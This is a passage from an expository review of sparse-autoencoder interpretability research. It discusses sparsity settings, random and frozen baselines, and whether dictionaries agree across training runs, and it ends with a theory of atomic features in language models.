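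The ranking of designs depends on details of training. When Korznikov and colleagues ran their four types on the same benchmark, TopK came out best and Matryoshka worst. With 20 active latents, the average cosine between a true feature and the nearest latent was 0.64 for TopK and 0.31 for Matryoshka. With 100, it was 0.83 and 0.38. The two groups used different measures of success and different training settings, so these figures don't show which group is right about Matryoshka, but they make it risky to conclude from one such experiment that a whole design fails.

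The vectors in these experiments are sums of sparsely active features, as the linear representation hypothesis requires, yet autoencoders miss or distort many of the features. This is a problem in addition to the one Bushnaq raised. But the made-up vectors are not passed to any later layers, so the experiments cannot test whether an autoencoder is more likely to learn the variables that a network uses than other variables.

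### A wrong sparsity setting

Researchers have to choose roughly how many latents an autoencoder may use per input. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2025) argue in *Sparse but Wrong* that this choice has a right answer, although researchers usually treat it as a free choice between sparser codes and better reconstruction.

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso began with five perpendicular features, each present 40 per cent of the time, so that two were active on average. One of them, here called the hub, tended to occur with each of the other four. An autoencoder with an L0 of 2 recovered all five exactly. They then started another autoencoder at the correct solution but allowed it an average L0 of only 1.8. Training moved it away from that solution, and the latents for the other four features each gained a component of the hub. When the correlations were negative, that component was negative.

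A case with two features shows why this happens. Suppose A and B are perpendicular and both rare, B is present in half of the inputs that contain A, and the autoencoder may use only one latent per input. A latent that points exactly along A leaves no error when A is alone and an error of 1 when B is also present. Tilting it 10 degrees towards B raises the error for A alone to 0.03 but lowers the error for the pair to 0.66. For small tilts, the error for the pair falls in proportion to the angle, while the error for A alone rises with its square, so a small enough tilt always lowers the average error. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso prove more generally that if L0 is below its true value, the correct dictionary is not even a local minimum of the reconstruction error.

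In a larger test with 50 features, of which 11 are active on average, they set L0 to 5 and compared a trained autoencoder with one they had built by hand from the true feature directions. The reconstruction error was 2.73 for the trained autoencoder and 4.88 for the hand-built one. Many papers compare autoencoders by reconstruction error at equal sparsity, and someone who did so here would reject the correct dictionary.

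Setting L0 too high did less damage than setting it too low. At an L0 of 18, many latents remained correct, but at 5 all of them were affected by mixing. An autoencoder that started with an L0 of 20 and ended at 11 still found the right features, while one that started at 2 never fully recovered.

Nobody knows the true L0 of a language model. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso look for it using the average overlap between a dictionary's directions, which rises when many latents absorb the same features. In their synthetic data, the overlap was lowest at the true L0. In Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.2-1B, it rose steeply once L0 fell below about 200, and latents were also best at predicting labelled properties of text when L0 was near that value. Many public autoencoders have an L0 below 100, so their latents may mix features more than necessary. The method is better at ruling out low values than at finding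 the best one, because one of the Gemma curves is nearly flat over a long range. At an L0 of 750, some latents seemed to be active too often and others too rarely, so there may be no single correct L0 for the whole dictionary.

Mixing differs from the composition in the giraffe example. A "red triangle" latent merges two variables and responds only when both are present. A mixed latent for "French poetry" still responds to French poetry, but its direction might include a small negative component of "Harry Potter", because the two rarely occur together. A higher L0 can eliminate the mixing. In a design with no L1 penalty, such as TopK, it can also remove the incentive to compose, because with two latents allowed per coloured shape, separate latents for colour and shape reconstruct it as well as a composed latent does.

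However, the correct L0 depends on what the features are. For the drawing half of Bushnaq's network, it would be 50 if the features are attributes and 1 if they are animals. The researcher chooses the features in made-up data, but what counts as a feature in a language model is the question under dispute. The overlap between latents doesn't settle it either, because it too describes only the dictionary and not what later layers use.

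### Three accounts of modular addition

One could instead train a small network and work out its variables by hand, but modular addition shows how difficult this is. In modular addition, numbers wrap around as on a clock, where five hours after nine o'clock is two o'clock. Researchers have analyzed small transformers trained on this task, and their explanation of the MLP block has changed twice.

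The network places each number on a circle. It stores the number a as cos(wa) and sin(wa), where w is an angle, such as 30 degrees for a twelve-hour clock. To add a and b, it can use the identity

cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa) cos(wb) − sin(wa) sin(wb).

This requires multiplication, which a ReLU neuron can't do directly. *Progress Measures for Grokking via Mechanistic Interpretability*, the original analysis, ran the MLP block on every possible input and argued that multiplying these cosines and sines explained its behaviour well. The paper didn't explain how the neurons carried out the multiplication.

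One of its authors later proposed an answer based on

xy = (x + y)²/4 − (x − y)²/4.

Neurons can approximate a square with several straight pieces, as in the earlier x² example, so the network could compute a product from two squares and a subtraction. *Modular Addition Without Black-boxes* later found that it uses a different mechanism, in which its neurons approximate an integral.

In simplified form, each neuron has its own angle φ and receives cos(wa − φ) + cos(wb − φ). By a standard identity, this sum equals

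2 cos(w(a − b)/2) × cos(w(a + b)/2 − φ).

The neuron applies ReLU, and its contribution to a possible answer c has the weight cos(wc − 2φ). If the angles φ are spread evenly around the circle, adding up the neurons approximates an integral over φ, and the total for answer c is proportional to

|cos(w(a − b)/2)| × cos(w(a + b − c)).

The total is largest when c is the right answer. For nine plus five on the clock, the total is 0.5 for the answer 2 and 0.43 for the neighbouring answer 3. Each neuron contributes one thin slice of an area rather than computing a square or a product, and only the sum of the slices has a simple meaning.

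Someone testing a dictionary against this network would have expected to find products at first, then squares, and later slices of an integral. All three are reasonable readings of a network with one simple task and few enough inputs to check every one. The network may still have basic variables, since the later account describes its neurons in detail that the original one left out. But this history shows that a simple formula can accurately predict a block's output before anyone knows which variables the block uses.

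### Networks that have learned nothing

A network with random weights avoids this difficulty, since it has no learned variables to find. Any structure an autoencoder detects in it must come from the data or the architecture. The experiment Marks mentioned in his reply to Bushnaq used such a network. He, Aaron Mueller and David Bau ran it on the MLP layers of Pythia-70m, a small open language model.

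The autoencoders trained on the randomised network looked bad. Their most interesting latents each responded to a single token, such as "man". Most of the others were active on more than a tenth of all tokens, with no obvious pattern. When the researchers randomised everything except the token embeddings, the best latents responded to a few related tokens, such as "make", "makes" and "making".

Bricken and colleagues reported a similar result in 2023 for a one-layer model with random weights. They found many single-token latents, and others that responded to seemingly arbitrary selections of LaTeX or code and had no sensible interpretation that they could find. They concluded that training gives the activations a richer structure than the distribution of tokens alone does. A commenter quotes the passage in the forum thread *Can somebody ELI5 how much I should update on the recent SAE...*

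Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, repeated the test on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. They trained TopK autoencoders on the residual stream of each trained model and of three random versions of it. One version had the weights from before training. For the other two, they replaced the trained weights with random numbers of the same average size and spread, keeping the trained embeddings in one and replacing them too in the other. As a control, they fed a trained model fresh random noise in place of every token, so that the same word never produced the same vector twice.

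The auto-interpretability scores came from a language model that wrote a description of each of 100 latents per autoencoder, then used the description to judge which marked tokens had activated the latent. In the control, it did little better than chance. For the larger models, the scores for trained and random networks largely overlapped. Trained and random networks were also much closer to each other on measures of reconstruction than either was to the control.

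Heap and colleagues did find a difference in what the latents responded to. They measured how widely each latent's activity was spread over different tokens. This spread increased with depth in trained models, as expected if later layers represent more abstract properties. It stayed low in random models, where most latents responded to one or a few tokens.

One latent from an untrained 6.9-billion-parameter network was active on the word "trainers" in texts about tennis coaches, medical training equipment and Asics shoes. Another, from a randomised network, responded to "Stark" in Starkville, Tony Stark and Stark Raving Solutions. Heap and colleagues found some latents in the trained network that responded to many different tokens and still had descriptions that predicted their activity well, but they found none in the random networks.

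A commenter in the forum thread explained that a latent for a single token gets a high score because it is easy to describe. The commenter also mentioned a latent for position in the text that an autoencoder would not find in a random network. In the 2023 discussion, another participant had already noted that automated scores could look similar whether or not the network's weights were random, perhaps because of single-token latents.

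Random layers also preserve much of the structure in their inputs. Suppose the inputs are sums of sparse features, x = Dz, where the columns of D are the feature directions and z contains their strengths. Multiplying by a random matrix W gives

Wx = (WD)z.

The directions are new, but the sparse strengths z are the same, so an autoencoder can still find them. Nonlinear layers complicate this, but Heap and colleagues found in small experiments that a random MLP's outputs were also easy to describe sparsely, sometimes easier than its inputs.

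The older and newer results are therefore compatible. Marks, Bricken and their colleagues mostly examined the latents themselves and found that those from random networks were simple or meaningless. Heap and colleagues found the same simplicity when they measured how latents spread over tokens, but the usual score doesn't penalise it. They also studied the residual stream, where token identity is especially easy to find because the stream still contains each token's own vector. Model size matters too, since random networks scored noticeably lower than trained ones in Pythia-70m, and the gap narrowed as the models grew.

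It isn't clear why the gap narrows. The larger models in these experiments also had larger dictionaries, which leave more room for latents that respond to a single token. But when Heap and colleagues varied the dictionary size eightfold on Pythia-160m, the trained and random versions kept roughly the same order, so dictionary size is at most part of the explanation.

A score tied to known content may better distinguish trained networks from random ones. Heap and colleagues cite work on networks trained on chess games, where autoencoders found considerably more meaningful structure in trained networks than in random ones. They suggest that the difference may come from the data, since a useful chess concept need not be rare the way an unusual word is. They argue that a high average score is not enough to show that autoencoders have found what a trained language model has learned, but stress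 that they are not claiming autoencoders miss it.

### Autoencoders with frozen parts

Korznikov and colleagues also applied the idea of a random baseline to the autoencoder instead of the network. They trained autoencoders with 73,728 latents on a middle layer of Gemma-2-2B, which is an ordinary trained model, and restricted some of them in one of three ways:

- With a frozen decoder, the dictionary directions are random and never change, but the encoder learns when to activate them.
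- With a soft-frozen decoder, each direction may move during training but must keep a cosine of at least 0.8 with its random starting point.
- With a frozen encoder, random projections determine when latents are active, while the dictionary directions learn freely.

They compared these with fully trained autoencoders on three common tests. The first was auto-interpretability, scored here on whole passages instead of marked tokens. The second, probing, measures how well the latent most closely associated with a property, such as profession or sentiment, predicts that property. The third, causal editing, transfers some latent values from one word to another, for instance from "Tokyo" to "Paris". A good edit makes the model place Paris in Japan but still treat French as the language spoken there.

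The best frozen versions scored 0.87 for interpretability against 0.90 for the trained autoencoder, 0.69 against 0.72 for probing, and 0.73 against 0.72 for editing. These figures suggest that random directions do nearly as well as learned ones, but they come from different frozen versions. The following figures are for the BatchTopK design with 160 active latents:

| Version | Explained variance | Probing, one latent | Probing, five latents | Causal editing |
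|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.85 | 0.72 |
| Soft-frozen decoder | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.72 | 0.73 |
| Frozen decoder | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.80 | 0.55 |
| Frozen encoder | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.73 | 0.64 |

No frozen version matches the trained autoencoder on every test. The frozen decoder scores well on probing but poorly on editing, and the reverse is true of the soft-frozen decoder.

The tests also measure different parts of an autoencoder. Interpretability and probing scores depend on when a latent is active, which the encoder determines. The encoder can still learn when the decoder is frozen, so a good score with a frozen decoder doesn't show that a random activation pattern is enough. The relevant baseline is the frozen encoder. Only about 30 per cent of its latents scored above 0.7 for interpretability, where 0.5 is chance, and it was the weakest version at probing with one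 latent. It still did better than chance at probing, perhaps because some of its tens of thousands of random latents will match a given property by luck.

#### How random is a cosine of 0.8?

The soft-frozen decoder matters most for the editing result. Korznikov and colleagues argue that its directions cannot match the model's features. Gemma's activation vectors have 2,304 dimensions, so the chance that any of the 73,728 starting directions has a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with a given feature is below 10⁻³¹⁵. They infer that the autoencoder must work by combining nearly random directions.

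The calculation is correct for an exact match, but a latent can point partly towards a feature. Let r be its random starting direction and f a feature direction at right angles to r, both of length 1. The direction

d = 0.8r + 0.6f

has length 1 and a cosine of 0.8 with r, so it satisfies the restriction. It also has a cosine of 0.6 with the feature. By luck alone, the best of 73,728 random directions would reach only about 0.09. A later component that reads f would receive a strong signal from this latent and usually very little from its random part.

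Several latents can also jointly represent a feature. If four of them each contain 0.6f and have unrelated random parts, the feature parts add up while the random parts partly cancel, so their sum has a cosine of about 0.83 with f. This takes more active latents than a single clean direction would, but an L0 of 160 allows some of this.

Stricter limits give a way to test this explanation. Korznikov and colleagues also required cosines of 0.9 and 0.95, which leave at most 0.44 and 0.31 of a direction's length for something learned. The table adds the fully frozen decoder, with starting directions drawn in the same way:

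| Largest possible learned part | Explained variance | Probing, one latent | Causal editing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.73 |
| 0.44 | 0.73 | 0.64 | 0.71 |
| 0.31 | 0.69 | 0.64 | 0.68 |
| 0 | 0.43 | 0.67 | 0.56 |

Korznikov and colleagues emphasise that probing and editing remain fairly stable as the limit tightens from 0.8 to 0.95. But when the decoder is fully frozen, so that the directions can't move, editing and reconstruction drop sharply, as one would expect if the small learned parts contributed much of the performance. Probing hardly changes, which also makes sense because it depends on the encoder. The differences in editing between the three soft limits are within the variation between training runs, so the drop with the frozen decoder is stronger evidence.

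#### What the small gaps mean

An edit that does nothing should get an editing score of about 0.5, because the score averages how often the intended fact changes and how often other facts stay the same. One frozen autoencoder for Llama-3-8B explained none of the variance and did no better than chance at probing, but scored 0.485 for editing. The trained version scored 0.527, and trained autoencoders on a later layer of Gemma reached only 0.51. Since training barely beat doing nothing in these cases, a close match between frozen and trained scores is weak evidence about learned directions. The result from Gemma's middle layer is more informative because both the trained and soft-frozen versions exceed 0.7.

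Random variation could also explain some of the gaps. In *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, Chanin (2026) ran standard tests repeatedly on one fixed autoencoder for the same Gemma layer and estimated how far apart two scores must be to count as different. The threshold was 0.016 for auto-interpretability and 0.035 for probing with one latent. By this standard, the interpretability gap of 0.03 is probably real, but the probing gap of 0.03 could be noise. These thresholds are only a rough guide, because the two groups didn't run the tests in exactly the same way.

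For editing, Chanin's threshold was 0.004, but this accounts only for variation between repeated tests of the same autoencoder. Scores from separately trained autoencoders in the frozen experiment typically varied by about 0.04, so the soft-frozen decoder's lead of 0.01 is not evidence that it edits better. In probing with five latents, the trained autoencoder beat the best frozen one by 0.05, well above Chanin's threshold of 0.012 for that test.

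Korznikov and colleagues repeated the comparison across two layers of Gemma, one layer of Llama-3-8B and two autoencoder designs, with three training runs each. Fully trained autoencoders did significantly better in all 30 comparisons on explained variance, 21 of 30 on probing with one latent and 20 of 30 on editing. Training the whole autoencoder usually helps, though often by a small amount. With only three runs per version, the lack of a significant difference is weak evidence that the versions are equally good.

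Two other common tests, both based on removing selected latents, are worse. Chanin found that an autoencoder's scores on them can fall the longer it trains, so that an untrained one would appear better. On synthetic data, one of the tests could give higher scores to dictionaries that matched the true features less well.

No one seems to have published a detailed reply to the frozen-autoencoder results, but Korznikov and colleagues themselves describe them as a criticism of evaluation methods and not a verdict on sparse autoencoders. The conference version of *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* likewise concludes only that current measures cannot certify that an autoencoder has learned meaningful features. That conclusion holds even if the soft-frozen directions are partly learned. A latent with a cosine of 0.6 to a feature is a poor copy of it, so if it gets as high an editing score as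 a fully trained latent, the score can't confirm that either one is a variable the model uses. The equal scores also don't show that the trained dictionary lacks such variables, because the test would give much the same result if it contained them.

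## Comparing dictionaries of different size, starting point and data

Nobody has a list of a language model's true features, but researchers can compare one dictionary with another. If features are real units of the model, autoencoders trained separately on its activations should find largely the same ones. *Ablating Archetypes* (2026) argues that a direction that reappears after training from a different random start is more likely to reflect structure in the model than an accident of one run.

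Disagreement between dictionaries is more informative than agreement. Nelson, Karaletsos and Locatello (2026) point out in *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders* that a method that gives a different dictionary each time cannot be reliably recovering the true one. But two autoencoders that agree can both be making the same mistake, because they minimise the same loss on the same vectors. For example, two autoencoders trained on Bushnaq's animal-drawing network would probably both return "giraffe". In *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP*, a survey of 138 studies, Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues (2026) also conclude that recurrence across runs does not by itself validate a feature's meaning.

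### Splitting and absorption

Bushnaq's step from "giraffe" to "fat giraffe" is a case of feature splitting, in which several narrower latents replace a broad one as the dictionary grows. Leask and colleagues cite a real example from Bricken and colleagues, who found a latent for base64, a way of writing binary data as ordinary characters. A larger dictionary had three latents in its place: one for letters in base64 text, one for digits in base64 text, and one for base64 text that encodes ASCII characters.

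A split may mean that the model treats the three kinds of base64 text differently, in which case the larger dictionary has found distinctions the model uses. Or the extra latents may only cut the same region into smaller pieces, as "fat giraffe" does in the drawing network. The activations look much the same in both cases.

In absorption, the broad latent remains in the dictionary but is inactive on some inputs where a narrower latent is active. Paulo and Belrose (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, mention a latent for words that start with L and another for the token "lion". The first should be active on "lion", but often it isn't. As with "red triangle", one latent represents the whole "lion" vector, so one is active instead of two. Anyone who uses the "starts with L" latent as a detector will then miss some L words that are common enough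 to have their own latents.

### What a larger dictionary adds

Leask and colleagues asked whether autoencoders find what they call canonical units, a unique and complete set of units that cannot be divided further. They trained eight autoencoders with 768 to 98,304 latents on one layer of GPT-2 small and moved latents from larger dictionaries into smaller ones, a method they call stitching.

For each latent in a larger dictionary, they found the most similar direction in the smaller one. If the cosine similarity was below 0.7, they classed the latent as novel, and adding it to the smaller autoencoder tended to lower the reconstruction error. If the similarity was higher, adding the latent tended to raise the error, because the smaller autoencoder then represented the same information twice. To avoid this, they removed the similar latents from the smaller dictionary when they added their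 counterparts from the larger one. By adding novel latents and swapping the others, they could turn one autoencoder into the next larger one step by step. The method also worked on two public autoencoders for Gemma-2-2B, with a similarity threshold of 0.4.

Of the 1,536 latents in the second-smallest dictionary, 657 were novel compared with the smallest. One responds to the phrase "make sure", and the nearest directions in the smaller dictionary have a cosine similarity of only about 0.3 with it. Adding all the novel latents to the smaller autoencoder lowered its error by almost 10 per cent. The larger autoencoder's error was 18 per cent lower than the smaller one's original error. Roughly half of its advantage therefore came from information that the smaller one lacked, and the rest came from using more latents to represent information that the smaller one already captured.

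The novel latents show that small dictionaries are incomplete, as expected if a model has more features than the dictionary has latents. The swapped latents are a bigger problem for the idea of a single right set of features. Some of them resembled several latents of the smaller dictionary, as "blue square" resembles both "blue" and "square". Larger dictionaries were therefore combining units as well as splitting them.

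To examine the combinations, Leask and colleagues trained a second autoencoder on the 49,152 directions in the first autoencoder's GPT-2 dictionary. It was trained to reconstruct each direction from about four of its own 2,304 directions. It split a latent for Albert Einstein into parts for science, famous people, Germany, electricity, astronomy and words that start with a capital E. It split a latent for the Android operating system into parts for mobile phones, operating systems and Californian cities. Given only descriptions of the parts, GPT-4o-mini picked the original latent from five options 73 per cent of the time, compared with 20 per cent for guessing. The parts also resembled the latents of an ordinary autoencoder with 3,072 latents.

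These decompositions explained 55 per cent of the variance in the directions. The best four of 2,304 random directions would explain only about 6 per cent, so the large dictionary has a good deal of shared structure. But almost half of the variance is unexplained, and "Einstein" may well contain something specific to Einstein.

Even a perfect decomposition would not settle the giraffe question. A model could look up facts about Einstein by reading the whole Einstein direction, and that direction would then be one of the model's variables even if it is a sum of other directions. The method could also miss attributes that a model uses. In the example with a thousand animals, each animal direction is an equal mixture of fifty attributes, so four attributes would account for only 8 per cent of it.

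Leask and colleagues concluded that no dictionary size is right for every purpose and that researchers should choose a size to suit the task. They noted that they had studied only two models and no very large dictionaries.

### Different random starts

Paulo and Belrose trained autoencoders that differed only in their random initial weights. Each had 32,768 latents and was trained on one MLP block of Pythia-160M, with the same 8 billion tokens in the same order. To compare two dictionaries, they used a standard algorithm that pairs each latent in one with a latent in the other so that the total similarity is as large as possible. They ran it once on the encoder vectors and once on the decoder vectors. They counted a latent as shared only if both runs chose the same partner and both similarities were at least 0.7.

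By this standard, two runs shared 42 per cent of their latents. The figure was 30 per cent for a dictionary of 131,072 latents on Llama 3 8B. When Paulo and Belrose compared nine runs on Pythia-160M, about 35 per cent of the latents in a typical run had no counterpart in any of the other eight.

Because of the threshold, these figures somewhat understate how much the runs agree. Suppose two runs find the same feature, but each run's latent has a cosine of only 0.8 with it and their errors are unrelated. The latents then have a cosine of 0.64 with each other and do not count as shared. The threshold can explain only part of the disagreement, because most similarities were either high or low, with few in between.

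Some unshared latents are interpretable. One responded to abbreviated country names in citations of United States Supreme Court cases. A language model could predict its activity from that description with 87 per cent accuracy, but its similarity to the latent it was paired with in the other run was only 0.10. A researcher who had trained only the other autoencoder might never have found it. However, latents that recurred in more runs tended to have better descriptions.

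Other teams have found much more agreement. Leask and colleagues found that 94 per cent of latents had a close match in another dictionary of the same size. Their autoencoders were generally smaller and used ReLU with an L1 penalty, while most of Paulo and Belrose's used TopK. In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) compared the designs on one layer of GPT-2, with 16,384 latents each and about 60 active at a time. They trained many copies of each design and counted how often each latent had a match of at least 0.7.

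| Design | Explained variance | Latents that recur in at least 95% of runs | Latents that recur in at most 5% of runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU with L1 penalty | 0.83 | 81% | 0.3% |
| JumpReLU | 0.88 | 62% | 3% |
| TopK | 0.89 | 52% | 10% |

The ReLU design has the highest agreement between runs and the worst reconstruction. Its penalty also gives the strongest incentive to merge "red" and "triangle". A high rate of agreement may therefore mean only that a strong preference built into the loss causes every run to learn similar features.

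The number of active latents matters in a similar way. *Neighbor Crowding Predicts Feature Stability in Sparse Autoencoders* (Lim, Dasari and colleagues, 2026) compares TopK autoencoders trained on Pythia-70m with 64, 128 or 256 active latents, using three runs at each setting. With 64 active latents, 64 per cent of latents had a match in both other runs. The share fell to 56 per cent with 128 and 3 per cent with 256. At the last setting most latents were hardly ever active, but even among the rest only about 16 per cent recurred. The layer has 512 dimensions, so an autoencoder that can use 256 directions at a time has many ways to reconstruct a vector.

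This fits awkwardly with Chanin and Garriga-Alonso's finding that a low L0 makes latents mix several features. Two runs with the same low L0 could agree closely because the same correlations in the data push both towards the same mixtures. Someone who chose L0 by how well runs agree would then choose a wrong value without noticing.

Gerasimov and colleagues also compared latents that recur across training runs (stable) with those that don't (unstable). Across 96 TopK autoencoders, a latent had a match in about three quarters of the other runs on average, but most latents had matches in either nearly all of them or almost none. Unstable latents were active less than half as often as stable ones, and their descriptions more often mentioned word fragments, capital letters or punctuation. Removing a random set of stable latents damaged the model's predictions far more than removing four times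 as many unstable ones. More training improved stability only up to a point, and about 8 per cent of latents were still unstable after 10 billion tokens.

Unstable latents may still reflect something real. Gerasimov and colleagues generated synthetic data with 100 features in 32 dimensions and placed 20 of the features in a single plane. Different runs recovered the other 80 almost perfectly and found the same plane, but they found different directions within it. Any two directions that aren't parallel can describe every point in a plane, so the data gave little reason to prefer one choice over another. In GPT-2, too, the directions of unstable latents from one run spanned much the same space as those from another. By the researchers' measure, that space takes up about 60 per cent of the layer's dimensions, so the plane is at best a simplified picture of it.

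Agreement between runs passed one test that auto-interpretability scores failed. When Gerasimov and colleagues trained autoencoders on a GPT-2 with random weights, the share of stable latents fell sharply, but some latents still got high auto-interpretability scores. Stable latents therefore depend on something the model has learned. But like Marks's earlier test, this doesn't show that later layers use the latents as units.

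Two autoencoders can even agree on every direction and disagree about which latents are active. Nelson and colleagues prove that this is possible, and the coloured shapes give a simple case. Suppose a dictionary has a latent for every pair, and a picture contains a red triangle and a blue circle. Its vector is

r + t + b + c,

which is also the vector for a red circle and a blue triangle. One encoder can report the first pair and another the second, with no reconstruction error in either case. Nelson and colleagues show that near-agreement on both directions and activity requires, among other things, that latents which occur together point in clearly different directions and that they occur in varied combinations. The combined directions for colours and shapes fail the first requirement, since the four involved here are not independent of one another.

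### More training data

If disagreement came only from too little training, more data should remove it. Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026), in *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, trained autoencoders of four designs on three language models, using 5, 25 or 50 million activation vectors, and compared each with a reference autoencoder trained on 500 million. They used Paulo and Belrose's strict definition of a shared latent. For Gemma-2-2B, the results were:

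| Activation vectors | Shared with the reference, BatchTopK | Shared with the reference, ReLU |
|---|---|---|
| 5 million | 2% | 28% |
| 25 million | 17% | 41% |
| 50 million | 29% | 47% |

Reconstruction differed little between these autoencoders. It was very close to the reference with 25 million vectors, and the gap was modest with 5 million. Scores for probing and for descriptions of latents did not consistently improve with more data. An autoencoder can therefore match the reference on the usual tests when fewer than a fifth of its latents are the same, which adds to the evidence that those tests are a poor measure of whether the latents are right.

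At 5 million vectors, the encoder and decoder comparisons gave the same partner in the reference for 67 per cent of the BatchTopK latents, although few partners were similar enough to count as shared. Ghosh and colleagues interpret this as a sign that recognisable counterparts emerge early and become more precise later. But a counterpart can be loose, and in one of their examples a latent for medical topics had a partner for mathematical expressions and code.

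A common starting point may also inflate the figures. Ghosh and colleagues print three pairs of matched ReLU latents, and in two of the pairs both latents have the same index number in their dictionaries, such as 2782. This would be extremely unlikely with separate random starts, so the runs probably began from the same weights. Latents that start out identical can stay similar largely regardless of the data. *Ablating Archetypes* criticises an earlier claim of improved stability for this reason. Paulo and Belrose suspect that a shared start also explains some matches between autoencoders in Gemma Scope, a public collection from Google DeepMind, because all of those autoencoders began from one random seed. The figures may be too high, but their rise with more data is still informative.

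### A theory of atomic features

In *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026) argue that all this disagreement is compatible with a single true set of features. On their account, small dictionaries learn the most common features first, and larger ones keep those and add rarer ones. Dictionaries differ because each has learned a different part of the set or has temporarily merged some of its features.

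The theory starts from one postulate, a precise version of the linear representation hypothesis. Under this postulate, every activation vector is a weighted sum of M feature directions, with no negative weights and at most K positive weights on any input. The directions must also be distinct enough that two different lists of K features never give the same or nearly the same vector. M is the size of the dictionary, and Peng and colleagues call K its description length.

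Their uniqueness theorem also requires that, for every group of K features, there are inputs on which no other features are active, and that the strengths of those K features vary freely. If K is 2, for example, every pair of features must occur in infinitely many different proportions. Under this condition, any dictionary that meets the same standard of distinctness and rebuilds every vector exactly has a description length of at least K. If it has fewer than M directions, it must use at least 2K of them on some inputs. If it has the same size and description length as the original dictionary, the two are identical.

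The coloured shapes don't meet the theorem's condition, because red and blue never occur together without a shape, and colour and shape always have equal strength. The composed dictionary can therefore use one of its 100 directions at a time while the separate one uses two of its 20, which the theorem would otherwise seem to forbid. If every proportion of colour to shape occurred, no finite list of combinations could rebuild each vector with a single latent. The theorem thus makes precise the idea that variety in the data favours separate units.

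The uniqueness theorem is about perfect dictionaries, which nobody has. A second result, the recovery principle, covers dictionaries that are too small and only approximately right. Let pᵢ be the share of inputs on which feature i is active, and let T(m) be the sum of these shares for all features outside the m most common. A dictionary of m latents then recovers every feature for which

pᵢ ≥ C · T(m),

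where C is a constant that does not depend on m or M. The autoencoder must have the right sparsity and come close to the lowest possible loss. The strengths of the features must vary smoothly, and of any two features, each must sometimes be active without the other.

Peng and colleagues illustrate the idea with a person who has to describe daily life using a small vocabulary. If a tree and a sidewalk always appear together outside the window, one word for both saves effort. But once a tree appears alone, the person has to say something like "tree-and-sidewalk without the sidewalk", and separate words for the two would have been better.

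The guarantee is weak. If the frequency of features falls with the square of their rank, the number that a dictionary is sure to recover grows with the square root of its size. A dictionary with 131,072 latents is 32 times as large as one with 4,096, but the number of features it is sure to recover is less than six times as large. In simulations, autoencoders recovered a much larger share of features than the guarantee requires.

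#### Why a broad feature might vanish and return

Many features come in families, such as "pet" with "dog" and "cat", in which the broad feature is active whenever a narrow one is. Peng and colleagues prove a version of the recovery principle for simple families like this and use it to explain splitting. A dictionary with one latent for pets will learn a direction that is mostly "pet", with a little "dog" and "cat", and is active for every pet. With two latents, the best solution is to learn "pet plus dog" and "pet plus cat", leaving no latent for pets in general. With three, the dictionary can learn all three features if two latents are allowed to be active at once. Peng and colleagues call the mixed directions molecules and the features atoms.

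On this view, a "fat giraffe" latent could disappear in a large enough dictionary with the right sparsity, which would have one latent for giraffes and another for fatness.

#### Three predictions

Peng and colleagues tested the theory on llama-embed-nemotron-8b and Google's gemini-embedding-2, two embedding models that turn a whole text into one vector for purposes such as search. They trained autoencoders of nine sizes, from 512 to 131,072 latents, on embeddings of 90 million texts.

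The theory predicts that many latents in a small dictionary should have matches in every larger one. In the dictionaries with 4,096 latents, 73 per cent of directions for Gemini and 69 per cent for Nemotron had a match of at least 0.7 in all five larger dictionaries. Comparing latents by activity instead of direction gave figures of 60 and 66 per cent. Common latents were more likely to persist than rare ones, as the recovery principle implies.

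It also predicts that dictionaries trained on different data should overlap. Across pairs of five datasets, 26 to 59 per cent of the autoencoder directions matched, compared with at most 15 per cent, and usually about 1 per cent, of the PCA directions. One of the five datasets contains the other four, so the lower autoencoder figures are probably the better guide to datasets that really differ.

Finally, broad features should appear alongside narrow ones in very large dictionaries. Peng and colleagues checked this with spelling, geography and biological species, and found the best latents in one of the two largest dictionaries at every level of all three hierarchies. The feature for texts that begin with "a" is the clearest case of one that vanishes and returns. The table shows how often the best latent for "a" was active on texts with four longer beginnings.

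| Latents in dictionary | "ah" | "ab" | "ap" | "as" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 512 | 100% | 96% | 88% | 99% |
| 2,048 | 100% | 24% | 34% | 39% |
| 131,072 | 100% | 95% | 93% | 98% |

In the middle dictionary, separate latents for "ab", "ap" and "as" had replaced the broad "a" latent in most of the cases they covered. In the largest dictionary, these narrow latents were still present, but the broad latent was again active in nearly all "a" cases.

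These dictionaries differed in sparsity as well as size. The smaller ones could use 32 latents at a time, and the two largest could use 128. When Peng and colleagues let the small dictionaries use 128 as well, the dip for "a" disappeared. They conclude that splitting may come mainly from overly strict sparsity, which fits the results of Chanin and Garriga-Alonso. This also means a larger dictionary alone may not bring back a lost feature.

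The persistent latents fit surprisingly well with the low agreement between random starts. Both sets of results suggest that most dictionaries share a core of latents, many of them common, and differ in a tail of others. Paulo and Belrose saw agreement fall as dictionaries grew, as expected if the added latents belong mostly to the tail. They took this as evidence that autoencoders diverge with scale, while Peng and colleagues would say that the larger dictionaries still miss some rare features. Testing still larger dictionaries with looser sparsity could help distinguish the two views, because the current tail should become part of the core if Peng and colleagues are right.

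### The theorem applied to a thousand animals

Peng and colleagues do not discuss Bushnaq's examples, so the following is an inference from their definitions. Suppose the model that stores a thousand animals in fifty dimensions receives exactly those animals as inputs, each with one fixed activation vector. If the features are the animals, then M is 1,000 and K is 1, because one animal direction reconstructs each vector.

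When K is 1, the condition on the inputs is only that every animal occurs. The directions are distinct enough if no two animals are nearly parallel. Both conditions hold, so the theorem applies and the animals are the atoms. Any smaller dictionary has to use at least two directions on some animals. The dictionary of fifty attributes is consistent with this because it uses all fifty on every animal, which is also why it is not the efficient dictionary.

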